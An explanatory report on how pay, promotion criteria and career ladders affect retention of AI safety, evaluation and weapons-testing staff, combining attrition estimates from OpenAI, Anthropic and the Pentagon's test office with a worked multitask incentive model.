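# How career structures keep or lose AI safety and evaluation staff

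## The staff, their employers and the parts of a career

Companies that build AI systems, and some governments, employ people to look for dangers in those systems before and after release. Armed forces have long employed people to find faults in weapons. The term "assurance staff" covers all of these people, whose job is to test, evaluate or limit a system rather than build or sell it. How long they stay depends partly on pay and belief in the work, and partly on the structure of the career: the grades above their own, the standards for reaching them, the esteem of colleagues, how much their findings influence decisions, and the job that comes next.

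AI safety and evaluation is a young occupation, and official statistics barely cover it. Rismani and Moon (2023), in *What does it mean to be a responsible AI practitioner*, studied a related group, company employees who work on fairness, ethics, privacy and related harms. They searched the US government's classification of 923 occupations and found no title such as AI ethics manager. Jobs missing from the classification have no official turnover figures. Much of what is known about keeping assurance staff therefore comes from older workforces, such as weapons testers and cybersecurity specialists, and applying it to AI companies takes some inference.

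### Three jobs

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has a team that tests each new model for dangerous abilities under its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules tying safeguards to what a model can do. Anthropic's job advertisement *Research Engineer, Frontier Red Team (RSP Evaluations)* describes engineers who check whether a model has crossed a critical threshold in cybersecurity, in biological and chemical research, or in autonomous replication (copying itself and running without human help). Heaton (2025), a member of the team, describes the work in *Come and work with me on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team*. Researchers begin with threat modelling, which means asking what catastrophic harm in a given domain would look like and which abilities a model would need to cause it. They then design tests for those abilities and build a sandbox, a sealed computing environment,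 to run them safely. They also build tools around the model to get its best performance, because a poor score may only mean that the tester prompted it badly. The engineers run thousands of variants and contribute to a report that is used directly in deciding whether to release the model.

The UK AI Security Institute, a research organisation in the British government's science and technology department, tests leading models before their public release, with the companies' cooperation. In 2026 it advertised a post, *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio*, to work on specialised models that design proteins or interpret genetic sequences. The researcher has to turn a vague worry about such a model into an experiment with a measurable result. This is difficult largely because a design that looks alarming on a computer may do nothing in a laboratory. The researcher therefore compares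 the model's output with published experiments and expert opinion, sometimes with the help of an outside laboratory, and then briefs senior officials. The companies make the decisions about safety, and the institute describes its role as supporting those decisions.

An action officer in the Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) works much closer to a formal power to approve plans. Congress created the office in 1983, after rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and an anti-aircraft gun, the Sergeant York, failed embarrassingly in tests, according to *Fact Sheet* by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a Washington watchdog group. DOT&E approves the plans for operational tests, which try a weapon under realistic conditions, and for live-fire tests, which show how well weapons and vehicles survive or inflict real damage. It judges whether simulated threats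 and targets are good enough, observes the tests, analyses the data independently and reports to the Pentagon's leaders and to Congress. Action officers assess individual weapons programmes. In 2025 the office had 173 programmes on its list, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal bodies for Congress.

All three do work in which success often means that something does not happen. If the evaluator at Anthropic is good at the job, nobody uses the model to build a weapon, and nobody can show that anyone would have. The title of Repenning and Sterman's (2001) paper on process improvement in ordinary firms describes the difficulty: *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*. An uneventful year can also look effortless from outside when it took constant small corrections. Weick (1987), in *Organizational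 culture as a source of high reliability*, drew on air traffic control and NASA and urged organisations to praise reliability internally, which is easy to do but does not put anyone on a higher grade.

All of them can also delay other people's work. In December 2025 GAO reported that Pentagon programmes cite problems discovered in testing among the causes of delay. The fault causes the delay and the test reveals it, but a programme manager who encounters both at once may not make that distinction. Resistance can start before a test has found anything. POGO recounts how James Burton, then an Air Force colonel, struggled for years to get the Army to approve firing live antitank weapons at its Bradley armoured vehicle with fuel and ammunition aboard, as it would be in combat.

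AI companies make the same tension part of the job. In *Data Scientist, Preparedness*, an advertisement for a post on the team that tracks catastrophic risks, OpenAI wants someone to reduce both missed harm and "over-blocking", meaning safeguards that get in the way of legitimate users. That aim is reasonable, but over-blocking is easier to see. Blocked customers complain, and the data scientist can count the complaints, while a harm that a safeguard prevented leaves little to count.

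### The parts of a career

A career ladder is the sequence of grades open to an employee, with the pay and authority attached to each. The AI Security Institute advertises its chem-bio post at five grades, from Level 3 to Level 7, so candidates can see the lowest and highest grades for this kind of post. Promotion criteria are the written or customary standards managers use to judge whether someone is ready for the next grade. The customary standards matter as much as the written ones, but are hard for outsiders to find out.

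A prestige hierarchy is the informal ranking of kinds of work by the esteem colleagues give them. No one publishes this ranking, but job advertisements contain hints of it. Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Risk Assessment, DeepMind* (2026) lists among its preferred qualifications a doctorate and papers at NeurIPS, ICLR and similar conferences, where machine-learning researchers build their reputations. Anthropic tells applicants for its evaluation post that they need no previous AI research experience. Both employers may be right about what they need, but someone who spends three years at Anthropic writing test infrastructure and internal capability reports could leave with a lot of skill and few of the papers Google DeepMind prefers.

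Staff on the same team may be on different career ladders. Rismani and Moon used 79 job advertisements and 14 interviews to sort responsible AI staff into seven occupations: two kinds of researcher, plus data scientists, engineers, managers, directors and policy analysts. An engineer and a policy analyst can work on the same problem while their managers judge them by quite different standards, and a reform that helps one may not help the other.

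Attrition is the number of departures over a period as a share of those employed. The retention rate is the share of a group of hires who still work there after a stated time. Teams with the same attrition can have different retention rates. If a team of 40 loses and replaces 10 people a year, its attrition is 25 per cent. If everyone is equally likely to leave, the share of the original team left after three years is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or 42 per cent, which is about 17 people. If the same 10 posts empty and refill every year while the other 30 people stay, attrition is still 25 per cent, but 30 of the original 40 remain. An employer who looks only at attrition cannot tell whether the problem is general or confined to those 10 jobs.

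### Ways of leaving

A departure can come about in at least five ways, and what would have prevented it differs from one to the next.

| Kind of departure | Who decides | What usually lies behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Resignation | The employee | A better offer, exhaustion, a blocked promotion, a dispute over principle |
| Dismissal | The employer, about a person | Conduct or performance, as the employer judges it |
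| Layoff | The employer, about posts | Budget, strategy or a political order |
| Internal transfer | Either side, or both | Another project in the same organisation that looks more attractive or more urgent |
| Lapse of a fixed-term contract | The employer, when it sets the term and again when it does not renew | Funding with an end date |

Higher pay might stop a resignation, but it would not have prevented the staff cuts at the operational test office in May 2025. According to GAO, the Secretary of Defense ordered a reduction in the office's civilian staff and an end to functions that were redundant or not required by statute. The order applied to posts, regardless of who held them. Fixed-term jobs are a third case, because the end date is set before anyone is hired. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, advertised a security research post in 2026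 with a term of only two years.

In practice, the labels for departures can overlap. The British civil service keeps a register of people dismissed for internal fraud, and it includes those who "would have been dismissed had they not resigned". Fraud is a rare case, but by including these people the civil service acknowledges that some resignations are in effect dismissals. OpenAI's advertisement for a safety post, *Researcher, Frontier Cybersecurity Risks*, describes the role as "at-will", which in American employment law generally means that either party may end it at any time without giving a reason. An outsider who sees only that a researcher has left may not learn what kind of departure it was. A layoff can also become a transfer, since the British civil service offers a redeployment interview scheme to staff at risk of redundancy.

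Internal transfers are the easiest kind of departure to miss because they don't add to a company's attrition. OpenAI announced its preparedness team in 2023 and, less than a year later, moved the team's head, Aleksander Madry, to a job on AI reasoning, according to the news report *OpenAI is looking for a new Head of Preparedness*. The safety team lost its leader, although he stayed at the company. By late 2025, when OpenAI was looking for a new head, the role covered threat models, capability evaluations and risk thresholds (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

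Madry's move shows why losses to an employer and losses to the field should be counted separately. OpenAI kept an employee, but the field of AI safety lost his working hours, unless the reasoning work also served safety. Other people change employer but stay in the field. Jade Leung, chief technology officer of the AI Security Institute, used to lead the governance team at OpenAI, and the institute's chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. Their old employers had to replace them, but they still work in the field. The field may have gained from their moves, because government testers who know how a laboratory works from the inside can ask better questions. People who leave a company lose their daily view of its unreleased models, but that loss is smaller than usual here because the institute gets access to several leading models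 before release.

### Experience and turnover

Even if an employer can replace the assurance staff who leave, one thing it loses is their memory of what went wrong before. After the cuts at the operational test office, action officers told GAO that they had more programmes to cover, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They also thought the loss of expertise made it more likely that weapons would reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. The weapon has the fault either way, but without an experienced officer it is less likely that anyone will write it down. These officers were judging the value of their own jobs, so their views call for some caution, though GAO itself concluded that the office had lost capacity for oversight. AI evaluators have a much shorter history to remember, but one who has worked through several model releases will know which tests have become too easy and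 which apparent failures came from bad prompting.

Experienced people have also had time to win the trust of the engineers whose work they check. The cybersecurity researcher that OpenAI wants must work with product teams to build safeguards into products, and keep the safeguards fast enough that users do not notice a lag. Such a person depends on colleagues to explain how the system really behaves and to mention odd results that nobody has written up. Colleagues may not confide in a newcomer this way for some time. It is hard to measure how long this takes or how much it affects the quality of a test, and the argument rests mostly on common sense.

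Security clearance puts a harder limit on replacement. The chem-bio researcher in London needs Security Check clearance, for which applicants should normally have lived in the UK for five years, and then Developed Vetting, a deeper investigation that typically requires about ten. The institute will sponsor a new recruit through both, but a biologist who moved to Britain two years ago would typically have to wait about eight more years to meet the residence requirement for Developed Vetting. When a cleared specialist leaves, there are therefore a good deal fewer possible successors than people who could do the science.

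Even so, zero attrition is not a sensible goal. The risks change as models change, and so does the expertise a team needs. Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) reported that Anthropic had been hiring analysts for chemicals and explosives, nuclear weapons, financial scams and cybercrime. A team that never lost anyone could add such people only by growing. Newcomers also notice things that long-serving staff have stopped seeing. Testers who work beside the same developers for ten years may come to share their assumptions, or just their reluctance to delay a launch. Some people turn out to be bad at the work, and it is better for everyone if they do something else. Low attrition can even be a bad sign, if staff stay because their shares have not yet vested or because no one else would hire them. Employers have most reason to prevent the loss of people with scarce knowledge, especially several at once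 or in the middle of a test programme. They can learn little about such losses from a single annual attrition rate.

A career structure affects three decisions: whether to join, whether to stay in the role, and whether to leave the employer. Candidates deciding whether to join weigh the grade and pay on offer against how the job will affect their chances of getting the next one. A researcher who expects evaluation work to produce no publications may never apply, and attrition figures don't count that loss. Staff reconsider whether to stay in the role at every promotion round. If the only higher grades are in management or product development, an ambitious tester can advance with the same employer by giving up testing. The decision to leave the employer depends on outside offers, what the person would forfeit by going, and whether anyone acted on their last finding. A candidate who can see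 no grade above the one on offer has a rough idea of how long to stay even before signing.

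## How many safety staff leave, and how it is counted

No AI company appears to publish an attrition rate for its safety staff. Outsiders have one former employee's rough estimate for one group of safety staff at OpenAI, some company-wide retention rates, and news reports about people who resigned. The retention rates are based on far more data than the estimate, but they cover recruiters and salespeople as well as researchers.

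### OpenAI's AGI safety staff in 2024

*Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), a Fortune article from August 2024, reports an estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who quit OpenAI that April. He said about 30 people there had been working on "AGI safety", meaning the control of future systems that could do most economically valuable work, and only about 16 were left. That is a loss of about 14 people, or 47 per cent. Kokotajlo said people had left steadily over the year, "individually giving up", rather than in a coordinated walkout.

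Goldman cites no staff list or personnel record for the figures. Kokotajlo, who supplied them, had been gone for four months by August, though he still had friends at the company. Both figures are round. If the group started with 27 to 33 people and ended with 14 to 18, the loss could be from 33 to 58 per cent. Goldman names ten of the people who left, including both heads of the "superalignment" team, so much of the loss does not depend on Kokotajlo's memory.

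His estimate leaves out people who worked on the safety of OpenAI's existing models, and it does not account for new hires. Some AGI safety staff had also moved to other teams inside the company, where they could do similar work. OpenAI defended its safety record in its reply to Fortune but, as Goldman reports it, gave no headcount. Within weeks, Sherwood News' *OpenAI's leadership is in upheaval but overall turnover is shockingly low* listed "half of the entire AI safety research team" among the company's losses, omitting the "about" and the restriction to AGI.

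### Two-year retention at whole companies

The most quoted retention figures come from SignalFire, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. Its yearly report on technology jobs (SignalFire, 2025) found that 80 per cent of Anthropic's hires were still at the company at the end of their second year, compared with 78 per cent at Google DeepMind, 67 per cent at OpenAI and 64 per cent at Meta. The Anthropic hires had joined between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. Some press reports misreported the 80 per cent figure. For example, *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) described it as the retention rate for people hired over the last two years, most of whom could not yet have completed two years.

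A two-year retention rate is easier to compare with yearly attrition once it is converted to a yearly exit rate. If a constant share *r* of the remaining staff leaves each year, the two-year retention rate *R* is (1 − *r*)², so *r* = 1 − √*R*. For Anthropic, *R* is 0.80, which gives a yearly exit rate of 1 − √0.80, or 10.6 per cent.

If the same share *r* of the remaining staff leaves at the end of each year, the mean tenure is 1/*r* years. Everyone works the first year, a share 1 − *r* works a second, (1 − *r*)² a third, and so on, and the sum 1 + (1 − *r*) + (1 − *r*)² + … equals 1/*r*. An exit rate of 10 per cent therefore means an average stay of ten years.

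| Company | Still there after two years | Implied yearly exit rate | Implied mean tenure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 10.6% | 9.5 years |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 11.7% | 8.6 years |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18.1% | 5.5 years |
| Meta | 64% | 20.0% | 5.0 years |

The formula counts the year in which someone leaves as a full year of work, so the tenures are about half a year too long if people leave throughout the year. They are also not forecasts, since Anthropic started in 2021 and nobody has worked there for nine and a half years. The exit rate may also change from year to year. A company that loses 5 per cent of its hires in their first year and nearly 16 per cent of the rest in their second also keeps 80 per cent after two years, but its managers would have more reason to worry about the third.

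SignalFire took its data from public LinkedIn profiles, so anyone who leaves and forgets to update their profile appears to have stayed. Retention at Google DeepMind may be overstated further. Nolan's 2025 article mentions reports that the company enforces noncompete clauses of six to twelve months on some researchers, who stay on salary without working. They may well continue to list DeepMind as their employer.

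The Anthropic group was also small, because the company had only 85 staff at the start of 2023, according to Pasricha in *Pro Weekly*, a newsletter from The Information. In a group that size, the gap of two percentage points between Anthropic and Google DeepMind amounts to fewer than two people. The 13-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI amounts to 11 people, which is harder to attribute to chance.

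None of these rates separates safety staff from everyone else, so a safety team could lose all its staff without changing them much. OpenAI had 770 employees in late 2023, by Pasricha's count. If 14 AGI safety staff then left, as Kokotajlo estimated, the group lost nearly half its members, but the company lost only 1.8 per cent of its workforce.

SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and that the ratio between Google DeepMind and Anthropic was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favor. SignalFire doesn't give the number of moves, so the first ratio could mean 80 against 10 or 8 against 1. It is also unclear whether SignalFire adjusted for company size. OpenAI had roughly two and a half times as many staff as Anthropic at the end of 2023, so if employees at each company had been equally likely to move to the other, about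 two and a half would have gone to Anthropic for each one who went to OpenAI. If the published ratio is a simple count, the imbalance per employee was closer to 3 to 1. "Engineers" again includes many people who never worked on safety.

The next edition, SignalFire (2026), gives no new retention rates for AI companies, though it describes how their mix of staff has come to resemble that of other large technology firms. The 80 per cent figure therefore describes people who joined Anthropic more than three and a half years ago, when the company was a tiny fraction of its present size. SignalFire still used the figure in the title of an article in January 2026.

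### Ten departures from a team of 30 or 200

Most readers learn about departures from lists of names, which don't show how large the team was. In a hypothetical company, ten safety researchers leave in one year and newspapers name them all. If the safety team had 30 members, it has lost a third of them. At that rate, only 13 of the original 30 would be left after two years, and the mean tenure would be three years. If the team had 200 members, it has lost 5 per cent of them, which is low turnover by almost any standard. At that rate, about 180 of the original members would be left after two years, and the mean tenure would be 20 years.

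Both team sizes are close to figures given for OpenAI. Zico Kolter, a professor who sits on its board, testified in 2026 in the court case between Elon Musk and Sam Altman that about 200 people work on safety there. According to The Verge Today's *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (2026), his count included alignment researchers and the teams that build guardrails, run evaluations, track catastrophic risks, write the rules for model behaviour and investigate misuse. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, which counts technical safety researchers worldwide, put OpenAI at 15 and Google DeepMind at 30. The two OpenAI figures differ by a factor of about 13, though both may be fair for what they cover. An attrition rate that takes departures from one definition and headcount from the other could be far too high or too low.

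*Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* gives what Olson (2026) calls a rough estimate of safety staff across the industry. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* reports her result as about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 per cent. Mentat objects that nobody has defined the category, since the total adds OpenAI's 200 or so to an xAI team of two or three. The objection is sound, and a clear definition would be hard to write. MATS Research, which runs a training programme for safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. It found that the leading companies separate safety research from building safety measures into products, and fill the product safety posts largely from their own engineers. An engineer who moves from a product team to one of these posts adds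 to the safety headcount without anyone being hired, and can leave that headcount without resigning from the company.

The safety share of a workforce does not measure attrition either, because it can fall when the company grows. *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (Intelligibberish, 2026) reports that OpenAI had about 4,500 staff in March 2026 and planned to have 8,000 by the end of the year. If OpenAI kept all 200 of its safety staff but added none, their share would fall from 4.4 to 2.5 per cent.

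### The ordinary-churn objection

AI researchers of all kinds change jobs often, and departures among safety staff may just be part of that pattern. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reported in the summer of 2026 that Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up run by OpenAI's former technology chief, had lost four of its co-founders within a year. Google lost two famous researchers to rivals in June. Axios lists motives including shares in companies about to go public, access to computing power, and influence over what gets built. A safety researcher could leave for any of these reasons without having a complaint about safety.

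The objection depends on the rate of ordinary turnover, for which SignalFire's publications suggest two different figures. Its 2026 report, in a passage on large technology companies, gives yearly attrition of about 9 per cent for engineers, against about 13 per cent for sales and design staff. SignalFire's undated *Code, culture, and competitive edge* says that "four-year tenures" among engineers fell from 59 to 52 per cent. If that means 52 per cent of engineers stay four years, then about 85 per cent stay each year (the fourth root of 0.52) and about 15 per cent leave. OpenAI's 18 per cent is twice the 9 per cent figure but not much above the 15 per cent one. It is also a rate for recent hires, who tend to leave more readily than longer-serving staff.

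More recent data come from Zeki Data, a British company that used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic hired 22 people into these jobs for each one who left, while OpenAI hired 5.7 and Meta hired 3. Google DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026.

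These ratios reflect hiring as well as retention, so a company that froze recruitment would see its ratio fall even if no more people left than before. Zeki also measured growth, which can be combined with the ratios to estimate a rough exit rate. A company that hires *k* people for every leaver gains *k* − 1, so its yearly departures equal its growth divided by *k* − 1. OpenAI's research and engineering staff grew by about 97 per cent a year, and 97 divided by 4.7 is about 21 per cent of the staff it had at the start of the year. For Anthropic, 152 divided by 21 is about 7 per cent. The growth rates are averages since 2022 while the ratios are for 2025 alone, and some of the leavers will have joined during the year, so the true rates are probably lower. Still, Anthropic's estimated rate is again well below OpenAI's, this time among technical staff only.

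At SignalFire's company-wide rate for OpenAI, 18.1 per cent a year, a group of 30 would lose about four people in the first eight months of 2024. Kokotajlo estimated that 14 left. Even if the true number was half that, the group lost people at nearly twice the company-wide rate, so OpenAI's average churn does not explain its losses.

But it may be better to compare the AGI safety group with OpenAI's other senior research staff than with the company average. Well-known researchers get more outside offers than the average employee, and OpenAI was losing senior people across the company in 2024. Sherwood News reports that the chief technology officer, the chief research officer and a research vice president all announced their departures on one day, and that only three of the eleven co-founders remained, though the vast majority of employees stayed. The safety group may have left at a similar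 rate to other senior researchers. The example is also affected by selection, since Fortune wrote about this group because so many of its members had left. A safety team that lost two people out of 30 would not have made the news.

A proper test would compare the departure rates of safety staff and other research staff at the same company, at the same level of seniority and in the same year. These conditions matter because companies lose people at different rates, senior staff have more choices, and a boardroom crisis or share sale can make a year's departures unusual. Matching people by time since hiring would also help. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for any AI company.

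The data for a first comparison of departure rates between safety staff and their colleagues probably exist. Zeki sorts Google DeepMind's staff by expertise. Specialists in language models and systems that handle several media made up 19.2 per cent of the past year's leavers but only 15.6 per cent of its joiners. The published results don't give separate figures for safety staff, but the companies could quickly calculate them from their personnel records. Until someone does, nobody outside the companies can say whether safety staff in general leave faster than their colleagues, though it is fair to say that OpenAI's AGI safety group shrank unusually fast in 2024.

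### Who resigns in public

No departure rate is available, and a count of public resignations misses everyone who left quietly. Those people probably differ from the ones who spoke. Researchers who leave over a principle have a reason to announce it that those who leave for more money or to rest usually lack. Some who would like to speak may also have signed agreements that stop them.

Counting departures from news reports can be misleading, as an invented example shows. Suppose 20 safety staff leave in a year, four over a dispute about safety and 16 for other reasons. Three of the four make public statements, and so does one of the 16. A reader of the news sees four resignations, three of them over safety, and concludes that 75 per cent of leavers go for that reason, when the true share is 20 per cent. The reader also misses the other 16 departures and so underestimates attrition.

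People who resign publicly are not always safety staff, either. *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (不懂经, 2026), a Chinese commentary on New York Magazine's interviews with eight people who had left leading AI companies, focuses at first on Jacob Coxon. He worked at OpenAI from 2023, moved to Anthropic in May 2026 and resigned four months later, frightened by what the next models might do. His concern was safety, but his job was to make models more capable and more autonomous, so his departure counts as attrition among capabilities researchers. The other interviewees' reasons for leaving included military contracts and a belief that they could study job losses better from outside.

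Many people who share such fears stay. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that when one researcher left Anthropic with such a warning, key colleagues who were staying publicly backed it. Using resignations to measure alarm would have missed those colleagues.

Even a simple count of moves in the news can double depending on which reports are included and how a move is defined. Keenable, which publishes automated scans of public reports, has two pages on researchers who moved between leading AI companies from January 2025 to August 2026. *Frontier AI talent movement* lists 25 moves, with OpenAI as the most common destination. *Half of all frontier-lab moves ended at Meta* covers almost the same period but lists 51 moves, with Meta as the most common destination.

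### Leaving a company and leaving the field

Adding up each company's losses would overstate the loss to the field, because some of the people counted are still doing safety work. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's superalignment team, moved to Anthropic after he resigned in 2024. *The AI lab revolving door spins ever faster* (Brandom, 2026) reported that Anthropic was continuing to draw alignment researchers from OpenAI, and that Andrea Vallone, one of OpenAI's senior safety research leads, had left. Anthropic's founders were also former OpenAI employees, who reportedly worried that OpenAI was growing its technology too fast for its safeguards (Nolan, 2025).

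Moves to nonprofits and governments are harder to trace. Zeki found that of the researchers and engineers who left Google DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25 per cent went to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI. The published figures do not show how many of the other 40 per cent went to start-ups, universities, charities or public bodies. The Chinese commentary mentions former employees who founded an independent auditing organisation, AVERI, but individual cases are not enough to calculate a rate. There seems to be no published count of safety staff moving between companies, nonprofits and government in 2026.

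Growth in the field doesn't show how many staff leave. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* found the equivalent of 620 full-time technical safety staff, when an earlier model had predicted 484. That is good news about recruitment, but it is compatible with very different rates of loss. For example, a field that began a year with 500 people would end it with 620 if it lost 100 and recruited 220, or if it lost nobody and recruited 120. In the first case, more than a third of the staff would be new.

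## Promotion criteria and work that is hard to measure

A manager deciding whether to promote an engineer can count the features that reached customers and check whether they arrived on time. A safety specialist may instead have test reports and a year without a serious failure, which could be due to good work, luck, or a model that was never dangerous. A well-known economic theory describes what happens when a job combines work that is easy to measure with work that is not. It explains why people neglect safety work, but explaining why they resign takes a further step.

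### Reward rates when each task has its own cost

Holmstrom and Milgrom developed the model in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) to explain why so many employers pay fixed wages even when they could tie pay to good measures of output. In one of their examples, teachers who are paid by their pupils' test scores may drill what the tests cover and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

In the simplest case, a worker has one task and puts in effort *t*. This effort is a burden equivalent to losing ½*ct*² in pay, so each extra unit is more tiring than the last, and *c* sets how fast the burden grows. The employer cannot see the effort, only a measure of it that includes a random error with variance *v*, called the noise. Pay is a fixed sum plus a reward rate *a* times the measure. The worker dislikes risk to a degree *r*, and values uncertain pay at its average minus ½*ra*²*v*.

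The worker chooses the effort that maximises *at* − ½*ct*², which is *t* = *a*/*c*, so a higher rate brings more effort. Suppose each unit of effort is worth 1 to the employer. The joint gain to the two sides is then *t* − ½*ct*² − ½*ra*²*v*. Pay drops out, because whatever the employer loses in wages the worker receives. Putting *a*/*c* in place of *t* and looking for the rate that makes the joint gain largest gives

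*a* = 1/(1 + *rcv*).

If the measure is perfect, *v* is 0 and the best rate is 1, so the worker receives the full value of each extra unit. The best rate falls as noise grows, because a high rate on a noisy measure makes the worker's pay depend heavily on luck for little extra effort. With several tasks, the same formula applies to each one separately if effort on one does not make another more tiring.

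Suppose a worker has two tasks, shipping (getting products out to customers) and safety, and *rc* equals 1. Launches are easy to count, so shipping is assigned a noise of 0.25, and its best reward rate is 1/1.25, or 0.8. Safety is assigned a noise of 4, so its best rate is 1/5, or 0.2. These numbers are only illustrative, but an employer can value the two kinds of work equally and still have good reason to reward shipping four times as strongly.

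### Tasks that compete for the same effort

In most jobs, safety work and shipping compete for the same hours, which the example has so far ignored. Suppose instead that how tiring the work is depends only on total effort, whichever task it goes to. If a unit of effort earns 0.8 when spent on shipping and 0.2 when spent on safety, the worker puts everything into shipping. Safety effort falls from 0.2 to zero, although the company still offers a reward for it.

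Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a worker will do both tasks only if an extra unit of effort earns the same in each. Raising the rate for safety work from 0.2 to 0.4 would therefore achieve nothing as long as shipping still paid 0.8.

In many jobs, tasks compete only partly for a worker's effort. Holmstrom and Milgrom also solve this case when the employer cannot measure one of the tasks at all, though the worker would do some of it unrewarded. Let *k* be the amount that a unit of one task adds to the burden of the other, and set *c* to 1 for both. The best rate for shipping is then (1 − *k*)/(1 + *rv*(1 − *k*²)). If *r* is 1 and the noise *v* is again 0.25, the rate is 0.8 when *k* is 0, about 0.42 when *k* is 0.5, and zero when *k* is 1.

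*k* is negative when work on one task makes the other easier. For example, an engineer who builds automated tests of whether a product works may be able to reuse them to check that it is safe. At *k* = −0.5 the best shipping rate rises to about 1.26, because rewarding shipping also encourages safety work. A company therefore has more reason to worry about its launch bonuses if safety work takes time from launches than if the two share tools and knowledge. Which case applies probably differs between a team that writes product tests and one that spends months studying biological misuse.

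### Weaker rewards for shipping, or separate jobs

One remedy is to reward shipping less. Suppose a release needs equal amounts of both kinds of effort and is worthless if either is missing, and that a unit of effort divided evenly is worth 1. The two reward rates must then be equal, and noise in both measures affects the worker's reward. The best common rate is 1/(1 + 0.25 + 4), or 0.19. To keep safety work going, the company has to cut its reward rate for shipping from 0.8 to 0.19, and people will put less effort into the job overall.

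If the company has no usable measure of safety work, the best common rate is zero, which means fixed pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a similar result for a building contractor whose courtesy and attention to detail matter a great deal but cannot be measured. The homeowner does best to pay a flat fee, with no bonus for finishing on time, even if the contractor does not mind risk. A flat fee works because, in this version of the model, people enjoy work up to a point and will do some without any incentive. That assumption seems reasonable for people who chose AI safety because they worry about it.

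Reducing the rewards makes sense only for an employer that needs the safety work. A company that values extra launches just as much would do better to keep the 0.8 rate and accept that the safety work will be neglected.

The other remedy is to separate the jobs. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider two identical workers and many small tasks, and show that each task should belong to only one worker. One worker should get the tasks that are hardest to measure, and the other should get the easiest ones, with stronger rewards for performance. A company can then pay generously for launches without drawing anyone away from safety, because the safety specialist has no launches to work on. This works only if the specialist has separate promotion criteria, because a promotion committee that looks for launches in both jobs gives the specialist a reason to seek launch work.

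Employers in other trades behave roughly as the model predicts. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research in which electronics firms tended to employ their own salespeople, rather than use independent agents on commission, when individual sales were hard to measure. Fast-food chains typically give the managers of company-owned restaurants no explicit bonus for sales or profit, while franchisees running nearly identical restaurants keep at least 90 per cent of sales after royalties. This is good evidence that measurement affects pay, but none of it concerns people whose job is to look for faults.

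Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge a weakness of separate jobs, which is that an employer cannot always divide responsibility for a product's quality from the work of making it. An AI evaluator can run tests alone, but needs the product's engineers to explain how the system behaves and to fix the problems found. Helping the evaluator then becomes part of the engineers' jobs. Because this help is poorly measured, they have the same reason to neglect it as they had to neglect safety work when it was their own.

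### From neglected work to departures

Nobody in the model quits over a badly designed bonus. Fixed pay only divides the gain between the employer and the worker, so the employer can always raise it enough to keep the worker. The employer also decides who does which job. We can use the model to study attrition only if we let people choose their jobs and stop the employer from adjusting fixed pay to compensate.

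The two reward rates now apply in separate jobs, with *r* and *c* both equal to 1 and the same fixed pay in each.

| | Shipping job | Safety job |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in the measure | 0.25 | 4 |
| Reward rate | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Effort chosen | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Average bonus | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| Cost of the effort | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| Cost of bearing the risk | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Net gain from the bonus | 0.24 | −0.06 |

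Someone who could do either job is better off by 0.30 in shipping. They will stay in safety only if its fixed pay is higher by that amount, or if the work itself is worth that much to them. In the model, the employer would pay the difference if it valued the work enough. But a company where fixed pay depends on grade may be unable to do so without promoting the specialist, whose record is hard to judge. The likely first result is a transfer to a product team, because the better-rewarded job is at the same company. Resignation becomes likely when another employer offers more than both jobs.

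In the last row of the table, where the noise is 4, a safety bonus leaves the specialist slightly worse off than fixed pay alone, because the worry about a bad draw outweighs the money. A company that introduced such a bonus to keep safety staff could lose some of them unless it also raised their fixed pay.

Better measurement improves effort more than retention. If careful reviewing cut the noise in the safety measure from 4 to 1, the best rate would rise to 0.5 and effort would rise from 0.2 to 0.5. But the specialist's net gain would rise only from −0.06 to zero, and shipping would still be more attractive by 0.24. The employer would have to close that gap with a higher grade or higher fixed pay.

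Holmstrom and Milgrom consider their model most suitable for pay over a month, a quarter or perhaps a year, such as commission, whereas a promotion is a single decision about several years' work. The longer period may help safety staff. If the errors in yearly assessments are independent, averaging four years of assessments cuts the variance of the error to a quarter. However, someone has to keep a usable record for four years, and the employee has to wait that long.

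### Prevention that leaves no record

Random error in measuring performance helps a good safety specialist in some years and hurts them in others, so their average rewards still reflect real effort. Prevention is harder to reward fairly because removing a danger early may leave nothing to measure, and the resulting error always undervalues the work.

Repenning and Sterman, who wrote about why people get little credit for preventing problems, did more than a dozen case studies in industries from telecommunications to oil. In their account, people can spend time producing things or improving the process that produces them. Skipping maintenance or training raises output at once, but the damage appears months or years later, when a manager is unlikely to connect it with its cause.

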